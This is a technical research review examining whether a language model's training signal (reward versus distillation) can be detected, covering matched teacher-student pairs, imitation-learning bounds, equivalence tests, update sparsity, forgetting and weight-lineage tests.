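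Policies that score about the same in familiar situations can still behave differently in unfamiliar ones. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distilled policies for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They trained students with the arm's shoulder in two, four or eight positions around the target. The students scored 1.17, 1.17 and 1.16 in those positions, but 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 in new ones.

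A student can also do better than its teacher in new situations. Weltevrede and colleagues trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in Four Rooms, a grid maze. It averaged 0.92 in its training mazes and 0.74 in new ones. They then combined students in groups of ten by averaging their outputs. These groups also scored 0.92 in the training mazes, but a group that had learned from a more varied set of teacher rollouts did significantly better than the teacher in new mazes. As with the Q\*bert student, the higher score rules out a matched pair, at least on new mazes.

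### How small disagreements compound

If a student disagrees with its teacher at 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of a 100-step episode without any disagreement is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. In practice disagreements tend to cluster, so more episodes have none. Long responses from language models are much more likely to contain a disagreement. At 5,355 tokens, the average length of the samples used to train DeepSeek-R1's students, a disagreement rate of 0.1% would leave fewer than one response in 200 without any.

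How much a disagreement matters depends on what happens next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds for an episode of $T$ steps in which every step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. Let $\epsilon_{\text{teacher}}$ be the student's disagreement rate on the teacher's rollouts and $\epsilon_{\text{student}}$ its disagreement rate on its own. Then

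$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+T^2\,\epsilon_{\text{teacher}},\qquad J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{student}}.$$

The $T^2$ in the first bound comes from $T$ opportunities to make a mistake, each of which can spoil up to $T$ steps. In the second bound, $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over right after it.

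In the corridor maze, each step in a corridor has a cost of 1. With a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps, and the student that wanders until the end incurs about 4.9. If the student has instead learned to leave a corridor as promptly as the teacher would, a wrong turn adds a cost of 2. The second bound then allows an extra cost of only 0.2, given a 0.1% disagreement rate on the student's own rollouts. At a disagreement rate of 1%, the first bound is 100, the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

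DAgger, which has the teacher label situations the student reaches, is meant to achieve the second bound. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds at least one of its policies satisfies that bound, up to an added constant, with $\epsilon_{\text{student}}$ replaced by the error of the best available student on all the situations collected. The proof assumes unlimited rollouts per round, a strongly convex loss, and a teacher that soon stops taking turns choosing actions. If one mistake can ruin an entire episode, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's advantage over plain imitation disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that DAgger can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

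Plain imitation doesn't always do as badly as the $T^2$ bound allows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed students that minimise the loss on recorded actions over whole rollouts in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Their guarantee concerns the chance that a whole rollout differs from the teacher's, rather than the error at a single step. If the student's network can represent the teacher's policy and uses the same weights at every step, and the total reward per episode stays within a fixed range, the student doesn't need more teacher rollouts as episodes get longer. They saw this with reinforcement-learned teachers on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider.

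A student that is too small or lacks memory can fail the first of those conditions, as Fan and Obst's memoryless goalkeeper did, so an experimenter can't rely on the theorem alone. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that, in continuous control, a good fit to a teacher's data guarantees a match only near the teacher's own rollouts. The experimenter therefore also needs to check the match on the student's rollouts.

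A matched student should reproduce the teacher's mistakes, so its trainer doesn't have to filter them out. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies students that learn from a noisy teacher but should perform as well as a noise-free version of it. Filtering out the noise can make the number of stored rollouts required grow exponentially with episode length, while a form of on-policy distillation needs only polynomially many.

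### When no student can match the teacher

Sometimes the teacher has information that the student lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors. On each trial, one door holds a reward, and each is equally likely to be that door. The reward is 2 if it is behind the left door and 1 if it is behind the right. Only the teacher can observe which door holds the reward. A student that copies the teacher opens each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.75, although it would average 1 by always opening the left door. Its forward KL from the teacher can't fall below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, however much data it gets.

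In an older version of the problem, opening either door earns a reward of 1 if the tiger is behind the other. The student can give up 0.1 to listen for the tiger first, which would leave it with 0.9. But the teacher never needs to listen, so the student never learns to, and it averages 0.5.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for avoiding this *imitation gap*. Once the student's observation is known, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. If two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student will make some errors. DAgger can't remove these errors, because the teacher's labels for those situations still conflict.

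The gap is small if the student can infer the missing information from its recent observations. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated walking tasks, in which teachers received the robot's exact state and students received a few recent observations. Distillation became less competitive with direct reinforcement learning as the researchers added random motor noise, which makes the robot's state harder to infer. They also found that distilling a teacher trained with extra motor noise could produce a better student.

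Mammadov and colleagues' method, Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning (RAIL), trains the teacher to be easy to imitate from the start. One encoder network processes the teacher's observations and another the student's. Training makes their outputs similar for observations from the same moment and different for observations from different moments, which favours information available to both. The teacher's policy receives only this shared representation and learns from reward. The reward isn't used to train the encoders, since that would lead them to include information only the teacher has.

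In one test, an agent starts at the centre of a grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher knows which corner, so the student has to search. An ordinary teacher succeeded every time, but its students succeeded in 24% of episodes after plain imitation and 38% after DAgger. With RAIL, teacher and student both reached 100%. When the researchers let the reward train the encoders, the student's success rate dropped to 28%. They also trained a separate network to guess the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations, and it was right 25.4% of the time, about the chance rate. As a control, they gave the students the teacher's observations, and the ordinary methods then matched or approached the teacher.

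RAIL doesn't produce a matched pair by itself, because its student doesn't learn its policy by imitation. The student runs the same policy network that was trained with reward, but with a different encoder in front. An experimenter could train a new student to copy a RAIL teacher. If the experimenter controls both models, it is simpler to give them the same inputs, as Fan and Obst did with their goalkeepers.

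### What equal accuracy hides in language models

Two language models that each solve 74% of a test can disagree on up to 52% of the questions if their failures don't overlap. Average accuracy also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three questions. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, for an average of 60%. Another solves each question 50% of the time. With 256 attempts per question, the second model is practically certain to solve all three at least once, while the first has only a 54% chance of ever solving the hardest.

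The same researchers came close to building matched pairs from language models. They took two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a version of each that had learned mathematics from reward. They fine-tuned each base model on correct answers from its reward-trained version, so teacher and student started from the same weights. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each base model on its own correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on the MATH dataset's training questions and on 500 test questions.

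| Model | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, test | 3B, training | 3B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
| Reward-trained teacher | 80.9 | 74.8 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| Student of that teacher | 80.5 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 64.5 |
| Base model trained on its own answers | 74.7 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.7 |

The 1.5B student's accuracy is within a point of its teacher's on both the training and test questions. The 3B student is also within a point on the test questions, but it beats its teacher by 5.7 points on the training questions. It has the same training accuracy as the model that learned from its own answers, although the two differ by 5.8 points on the test questions. Comparing accuracy on only one set of questions could therefore lead someone to pair the wrong models.

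Kim and colleagues describe the 1.5B student as on par with its teacher, which is fair for average accuracy. But two models can have similar average accuracy without solving the same questions or giving similar probabilities to the next token. The researchers also used a special prompt format for the 1.5B teacher and, by default, the bare question for other models. A check for a matched pair should use the same prompt and sampling settings for both.

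Models can also reach the same answer in different ways. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts written solutions into trees of partial solutions and records the order in which the model moved between them by calculating, verifying or backtracking. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy, but R1 tried more candidate solutions and a smaller share of its attempts succeeded.

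Zeng and colleagues then compared two of DeepSeek's distilled students with R1 and with the Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which they treated as the students' base models. Tree similarity measures how alike two models' breakdowns of a problem are, and jump similarity measures how alike their sequences of moves are. Both have a maximum of 1. Besides MATH-500, they used the Game of 24, in which the model must make 24 from four numbers.

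| Student and task | Tree similarity to base | Tree similarity to R1 | Jump similarity to base | Jump similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students are closer to R1 than to their bases in seven of the eight comparisons, in one case by a tiny margin. The exception is the 32B student, which breaks down MATH-500 problems more like its base. These scores ignore the content of the steps, so two different solutions can count as identical. They also depend on another language model to draw the trees, and people who checked its MATH-500 trees judged about 80% of them correct. The similarity between two runs of R1 on the same problem would be a natural yardstick, since a student can't be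 expected to match R1 more closely than a second run of R1 does.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the 32B student with QwQ-32B, a reward-trained model of the same size, though neither model was trained to copy the other. QwQ-32B explored and verified more, and it more often kept going after it had found the answer. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't strictly controlled, because the training data and the length of training may differ greatly. Reward may therefore not explain the differences in behavior.

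Most comparisons of public checkpoints have this problem, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much the training data can matter. Given 256 attempts per question, DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025, against 56.7% for its base model. Kim and colleagues trained another student only on questions that the base model could already solve. It became more accurate, but it didn't solve more questions when given many attempts. They conclude that DeepSeek's student had acquired new knowledge from its training samples. A diagnostic that distinguished DeepSeek's student from a reward-trained model might be detecting that knowledge.

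### Deciding how close is close enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few questions, it can easily miss a real difference. If a teacher solves 15 of 20 questions and its student solves 12, the 15-point gap isn't statistically significant, but it is too large to call the two models matched.

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, starts by assuming that teacher and student differ. The experimenter first chooses a tolerance $\delta$, the largest difference that would still count as a match. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and the experimenter concludes that the two match only if the data rule out both possibilities. In the usual version, at the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference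 lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

This check can take thousands of questions. In Kim and colleagues' 1.5B pair, the student's test accuracy is 0.6 points below the teacher's. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions once, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −5.1 to +3.9 points. The pair would pass with a tolerance of 6 points but fail with 2. To pass at 2 points with the same observed difference, each model would need about 5,200 questions. Giving both models the same questions and sampling several answers to each would reduce that number.

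The experimenter has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards it's always possible to pick one that the pair satisfies. The variation between repeated measurements is some guide to how large the tolerance should be. Kim and colleagues report the 1.5B teacher's test accuracy as 74.8% in one table and 74.2% in another, and the gap between teacher and student is no larger than this 0.6-point difference.

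A matched pair needs more than one tolerance. Besides the difference in score, the experimenter can limit the share of situations in which teacher and student prefer different actions. The experimenter can also limit the KL divergence between them, stating its direction and measuring it on both teacher rollouts and student rollouts. For unfamiliar situations, the experimenter also has to fix the list of test situations in advance. No finite list covers every situation, so the result only shows that the pair matches on that list.

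### The limit on tests that use only outputs

Suppose, however, that a pair did match exactly on every possible input. Then no test that uses only outputs could tell which model learned from reward. Such a test sends inputs $x_1, x_2,\dots$ to a model, perhaps choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and receives outputs $y_1, y_2,\dots$ If $r$ is the test's rule for choosing inputs and $q$ gives the teacher's output probabilities, the probability of a particular exchange is

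$$\prod_i r(x_i\mid x_{<i},y_{<i})\;q(y_i\mid x_i).$$

For the student, $p$ replaces $q$. Since $p$ and $q$ are equal on every input, every exchange is equally likely with either model. The test therefore labels both models "reward" with the same probability $c$. It is right about the teacher with probability $c$ and about the student with probability $1-c$, so its average accuracy is one half. Reading the output probabilities directly wouldn't help, because those are equal too. The argument covers only outputs, so a test that uses weights or internal activations might still distinguish the models.

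A theorem from Foster and colleagues, which Sriraman and colleagues restate, limits the difference in score between two policies by the distance between their distributions of rollouts, so policies with identical distributions score the same under every reward function. Conversely, if the distributions differ, some reward function gives the two policies different scores. Equal scores on one task are weak evidence that two policies behave alike because they cover only one reward function.

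Real pairs match only approximately, and small differences add up. The KL divergence between two policies' whole rollouts is the sum of the average divergences at each step. At 0.001 per step, a 100-step rollout has a divergence of 0.1. By a standard inequality, a test given one such rollout, equally likely to come from either model, can then be right at most 61% of the time. Over 20 independent rollouts the divergence reaches 2, and the inequality no longer rules out near-perfect accuracy. The divergence tolerated in a pair should therefore depend on how many rollouts the diagnostic will use. An experimenter can check a pair by training a classifier to separate teacher from student using that many rollouts. If the classifier succeeds, a diagnostic with access to the same outputs could also succeed by detecting differences in those outputs.

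## Whether update sparsity and forgetting reveal the training signal

A test that uses only outputs cannot distinguish the models in a perfectly matched pair, but one that examines the weights might. Two differences look promising. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged and to preserve more of the model's older skills. Measuring either difference requires both the starting checkpoint and the finished model. Neither is a useful diagnostic, however, if it is caused by something that merely tends to accompany reward, such as a low learning rate.

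### Three measures of change in the weights

A neural network keeps most of its weights in matrices. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices before training and $W_+$ the same matrix afterwards, with $\Delta W=W_+-W_0$. *Update sparsity* is the share of entries that training left unchanged, within a stated threshold:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\#\{(i,j):\ W_{+,ij}\approx W_{0,ij}\}}{\text{number of entries}}.$$

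The other two measures treat the matrix as a transformation from inputs to outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this transformation into separate channels, each leading from one input direction to one output direction. The strength of channel $i$ is its singular value $\sigma_i$, and the strongest channels give the matrix's *principal directions*. *Spectral drift* measures how far the strengths have moved, and *principal-subspace rotation* measures how far the strongest directions have turned:

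$$\text{drift}=\frac{\lVert\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma(W_0)\rVert_2},\qquad \cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^{\top}U_{+,k}\big).$$

Here $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$ contain the $k$ strongest output directions before and after training, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets. The same formula works for input directions.

A matrix with four entries shows how differently these measures can behave. Compare two updates to the same $W_0$:

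$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_A=\begin{pmatrix}3.3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}2.989&-0.087\\0.261&0.996\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Update | Sparsity | Spectral drift | Rotation of strongest output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_A$: one entry grows by a tenth | 75% | 0.095 | 0° |
| $W_B$: all outputs turn by 5° | 0% | 0 | 5° |

Update A changes only one of the four entries but strengthens a channel. Update B changes all four but leaves both channels' strengths unchanged. So an update's sparsity doesn't determine its size.

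Sparsity also depends on rounding. Language model weights are usually stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 60 steps in the same direction to change at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and about six at $10^{-5}$, even if the training program keeps a more precise copy in which small steps can add up.

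### Sparse updates in public checkpoints

The claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights comes mainly from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public checkpoints from before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. In ten models trained by methods they class as reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged. In three models trained by supervised fine-tuning, 6–15% were unchanged.

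Six of those ten models learned from stored responses and never received a score for a new rollout. Some of them used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The other four learned from their own scored rollouts and had update sparsities of 68.5% to 86.0%.

The high figures are partly due to the threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-8}$, the model at 96.0% drops to 71.8%, and one trained on its own scored rollouts drops from 80.8% to 52.5%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a fixed threshold misleads. Such a threshold treats weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other and bfloat16 has more than a hundred values between them. The paper instead counts a weight as unchanged if it has moved by at most 0.1% of its size, which for bfloat16 means the stored value is identical.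 By this rule, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged in the paper's checkpoints, and reinforcement learning left 36.3–91.7% unchanged. The ranges still don't overlap, but the gap between them is much smaller.

In most of these comparisons, the two kinds of training also did different jobs: supervised fine-tuning turned a pretrained model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length, and reinforcement learning then refined the result. One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons is fairer because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar mathematics scores. Supervised training left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.3% unchanged. The learning rates and training data may still have differed, though.

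Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the sparse updates. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting policy made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. The similarity of the training data to the model's own output mattered more. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only 6.8–7.7% unchanged, compared with 81.4% when the model had first had supervised training on similar data.

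The DPO result shows that a method usually classed as reinforcement learning can produce dense updates. The 91.2% figure is weaker evidence that supervised training can produce sparse ones. A correctness check selected the answers, which makes this model close to a reward-trained one.

### Why reward-trained updates might avoid the strongest directions

Zhu and colleagues consider sparsity a side effect of a more basic tendency. In their account, an update passes through three "gates".

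The first gate limits the size of each step. In reinforcement learning the model samples its own rollouts and makes the better ones more likely, so its policy changes only a little at a time. If the KL divergence between the policies before and after a step is at most $K$, the change in the weights is limited to roughly

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt{2K/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the weights, in the least sensitive direction that the update uses.

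The second gate is the structure of the pretrained matrix. A small update can't do much to the strongest channels if they are clearly stronger than the rest. No singular value can move by more than $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$, the largest singular value of the update. The rotation of the top $k$ directions obeys

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}.$$

In the small matrix above, the two strengths differ by 2, so an update of size 0.1 can turn the strongest direction by at most 2.9°. Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that the structure steers updates away from the principal directions and towards those where a change disturbs the model's behaviour least.

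The third gate is rounding. Many of the remaining changes are too small for bfloat16 to register, and the update looks sparse.

The first two gates, the limits on drift and rotation, apply to any small update, with or without a reward. A student that learns from errors in equally small steps would therefore also preserve the strongest directions, so the evidence for steering matters more. Zhu and colleagues marked the "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the strongest channels are kept. Reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict, and the smallest entries more often. Rounding alone could produce some of this pattern, because a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes.

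They also restricted reinforcement learning to parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When only the principal half of the weights could change, the policy moved away from its starting point slowly. Training only the non-principal and smallest weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary training. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can work without updating the principal weights, although rounding may again limit updates to the large ones.

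In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the internal coordinates of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. Reinforcement learning normally changes many of the same weight entries across runs. In the rotated layers, this overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure determines where updates fall. But rotation also changes what every entry represents, so even the same change in what the layer computes would alter different entries. The experiment also had no supervised arm, so it can't show whether imitation would behave differently.

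Two further results show more directly that training on reward does not by itself make updates sparse. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning with weights in float32, a more precise format, and found identical performance with none of the sparsity.

### On-policy distillation between the two

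If sparsity came from a model learning on its own rollouts, a student trained by on-policy distillation should look like a reward-trained model. Shen and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, using Zhu and colleagues' measures. The angles are from one representative layer, and the drift figures are given as orders of magnitude.

| Training | Unchanged weights | Rotation | Spectral drift |
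|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | Above 10° | $10^{-3}$ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | About 1° | $10^{-4}$ |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.2% | Below 0.5° | $10^{-5}$ |

This looks like a scale running from error to reward, but the first row isn't comparable with the other two. Shen and colleagues measured the supervised update from the pretrained base model to the fine-tuned checkpoint. They measured the other two updates from that fine-tuned checkpoint. The training itself also differed:

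| Training | Starting checkpoint | Learning rate | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B-Base | $10^{-5}$, falling to $10^{-6}$ | About 5,375 | General reasoning examples |
| On-policy distillation | The fine-tuned checkpoint | $10^{-6}$ | 299 | Mathematics problems |
| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned checkpoint | $10^{-6}$ | 1,023 | The same mathematics problems |

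Supervised fine-tuning used a peak learning rate ten times higher than reinforcement learning and ran for more than five times as many steps. Because bfloat16 rounding can erase small updates, supervised fine-tuning would probably change many more weights whatever training signal it used.

Comparing the last two rows is much more informative. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning had the same starting point, learning rate and problems, but distillation changed about twice as many weights in less than a third of the steps, so neither learning rate nor training length can explain the difference. One plausible explanation is the amount of feedback. A teacher corrects every token, whereas a reward for the final answer applies equally to good and bad steps. Successive updates from this noisy signal partly cancel, so fewer weights move far enough to register. If so, sparsity reflects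 how detailed the feedback was, and a reward for every step might also produce denser updates.

This isn't a matched pair, however. The distillation teacher was Qwen3-32B rather than the reward-trained model, so the student was learning a different policy.

Shen and colleagues also tracked the *stable rank* of the update $\Delta W$ during training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of $\Delta W$ divided by the largest of those squares, and it measures roughly how many directions carry most of the change. It is 1.25 for an update with singular values 2 and 1, and 2 for an update with two equal singular values. Stable rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell during reinforcement learning, and stayed low during on-policy distillation. Switching distillation to off-policy rollouts hardly affected it, but mixing in enough of the reward signal did.

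This is some evidence that the objective affects the update separately from the source of the rollouts. The difference would be hard to detect in a finished model, though, because distillation and reinforcement learning ended with similar stable ranks. An experimenter would need checkpoints from during training.

### Does reward prevent forgetting?

Forgetting is the loss of older skills while a model learns a new task. It is a difference in behaviour, so a student that also matches its teacher on the older tasks has forgotten just as much, and forgetting can't distinguish the two. It could still help identify the training signal of other models if reward were what prevented forgetting.

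Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. The supervised models learned from answers written by other models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, while the reinforcement-learned models learned from their own answers.

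To find out which difference mattered, they tested two more methods on the science task. Models trained with 1–0 Reinforce, which ignores incorrect rollouts, forgot roughly as little as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Models trained on stored correct and incorrect answers forgot roughly as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting thus seemed to depend on whether a model learned from its own rollouts rather than on whether it learned from mistakes.

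Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the policy moves. The KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on the new task and averaged over the base model's outputs, predicted forgetting well. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a smaller experiment with images it accounted for 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%.

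They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to where it started. For example, a model asked to name any even digit might start by giving each of the five even digits a probability of 0.12 and each odd digit 0.08. The closest always-correct policy gives each even digit 0.2, at a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$ from the original, averaged over the new policy's choices. A supervised model trained only on the answer "0" also ends up always correct, but much further from the original, at $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.12$.

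In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small classifier, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing images. One supervised version used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In the reinforcement learning version, the network received a reward whenever its label had the right parity.

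In this setting, the distilled student mentioned earlier matched its reward-trained teacher's trade-off between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing. Another supervised network did better than reinforcement learning. Its labels came from the distribution closest to the pretrained network's own among those that are always correct. The researchers could calculate that distribution exactly for this task.

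In this test, low forgetting came from the policy the network was learning, and a supervised student could acquire it without any reward. The test is a limited guide to language models because it used a tiny classifier that makes a single decision per image, so errors could not compound over a rollout.

### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a similar check on language models. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students, which trained without a reward on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They tested all eight combinations of rollout source (teacher or student), loss (forward or reverse KL) and learning rate ($1\times10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$), with three random seeds each. They kept the other training settings fixed, including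 the length of 150 steps.

| | Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$ | Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |
| Average score on seven other benchmarks | Changed by at most 1.3 points | Fell by 11.2–14.0 points |

The ranges cover both sources of rollouts and both directions of KL, so the learning rate mattered far more than either. When the other settings were equal, students that learned from the teacher's rollouts had updates at least as sparse as those of students that learned from their own. With forward KL, every student averaged 71–73% on the new tasks. Students with nearly the same accuracy on the new tasks could therefore differ by about 30 points in sparsity and more than 10 points in forgetting, mainly because of their learning rates.

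Piskorz and colleagues then tried six learning rates on Countdown, and sparsity fell steadily as the rate rose. They also mixed the two sources of rollouts by sampling each token from

$$\pi_\lambda(y)\ \propto\ p(y)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;q(y)^{(1-\lambda)/2},$$

where $p$ is the student and $q$ the teacher. A $\lambda$ of −1 gives the teacher's rollouts and a $\lambda$ of 1 the student's, and values beyond these exaggerate the difference between them. Sparsity and forgetting changed little along the whole range, compared with the effect of the learning rate.

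Most of this held up in further tests. The learning rate remained the main influence when the limit on gradient size was removed, and when the KL was estimated from single tokens. It was also the main influence in a longer mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5 models, in which 92–93% of weights were unchanged at the lower rate and 63–70% at the higher, though that experiment had only one run per combination. In another experiment with Qwen2.5 at the higher rate, rollouts closer to the student's own generally made forgetting worse.

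The source of the rollouts did have other effects. For instance, students that learned from their own rollouts did better on a harder version of Countdown, and when trained with reverse KL they were less likely to pick up a teacher's habit of answering in Spanish.

These results contradict Shenfeld and colleagues on the importance of learning from one's own rollouts, but not on whether low forgetting requires a reward. The learning rate can't fully explain the disagreement, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a range of rates, starting at the same $1\times10^{-5}$. The targets may be part of the explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues' supervised models copied single written answers from unrelated models, whereas Piskorz and colleagues' students received the full probabilities of a teacher from the same model family. A higher learning rate may also cause forgetting by moving the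 policy further from the base model, which would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' account. Measuring that distance for each student would test this.

### What remains of the two signatures

The sparsity figures from different studies aren't directly comparable, since the studies differ in both their thresholds and their designs.

| Study | Largest change that counts as none | Unchanged, supervised or distilled | Unchanged, reinforcement learning | Main weakness for this question |
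|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ | 6–15% in public checkpoints | 68.5–96.0% | Start, data and length of training differ |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.1% of the weight | 0.6–18.8% | 36.3–91.7% | Mostly the same |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.1% of the weight | 8.1% supervised, 51.6% distilled on-policy | 77.2% | Supervised update has a different start and a higher learning rate |
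| Piskorz and colleagues | Just under $10^{-6}$ | 51.9–89.6% | None tested | No reward-trained model |

Piskorz and colleagues repeated their measurement with a threshold a hundred times smaller and got much the same result. That would be surprising if the weights could change by tiny amounts, so rounding probably produced much of the sparsity in their students as well.

Update sparsity doesn't show whether a model learned from rewards or from errors. Students that learned only from errors kept almost 90% of their weights unchanged, more than most of the reward-trained models in the table. And reinforcement learning produced dense updates when the learning rate was higher or the weights were more precise. Someone examining a finished model usually doesn't know the learning rate or precision used in training, so they can't correct for them.

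Shen and colleagues' comparison between on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning leaves room for a weaker claim, that a reward for the final answer may change fewer weights than a teacher's correction of every token when the starting model, learning rate, precision and problems are the same. A matched pair could test this properly. The student would start from the same checkpoint as the reward-trained teacher and learn to copy it, using the same optimizer settings and number of training steps. If the student's update were still denser, an experimenter could reward each step of the answer to see whether the difference came from using a reward or from giving less frequent feedback.

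Low forgetting is even weaker evidence of the training signal. It can result from a low learning rate, or from targets close to what the model would have written anyway. The digit experiment showed that a student can also inherit it from a reward-trained teacher. In that case, low forgetting is evidence of where the behaviour originated, but not of the last training signal.

The spectral measures have had less testing. Piskorz and colleagues' main comparisons cover sparsity and forgetting, not rotation or drift. Rotation and drift both grow with the size of the update, so an experimenter should at least compare models whose weights have moved equally far.

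### Tests of shared ancestry

Another test, the *weight-lineage test*, compares two models' weights to determine whether one descends from the other or both descend from the same checkpoint. It can be very accurate and still provide no information about reward. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that related models are easy to identify. If the original weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and two fine-tuning runs each add independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the correlation between the two finished models' weights is still about 0.999. For two models pretrained separately from different random weights, it should be close to zero.

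Relabelling a model's internal coordinates can make such an entry-by-entry comparison fail. The rotations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did this without changing the model's outputs. But they also did not change the singular values of the rotated matrices, so a lineage test based on singular values would still work.

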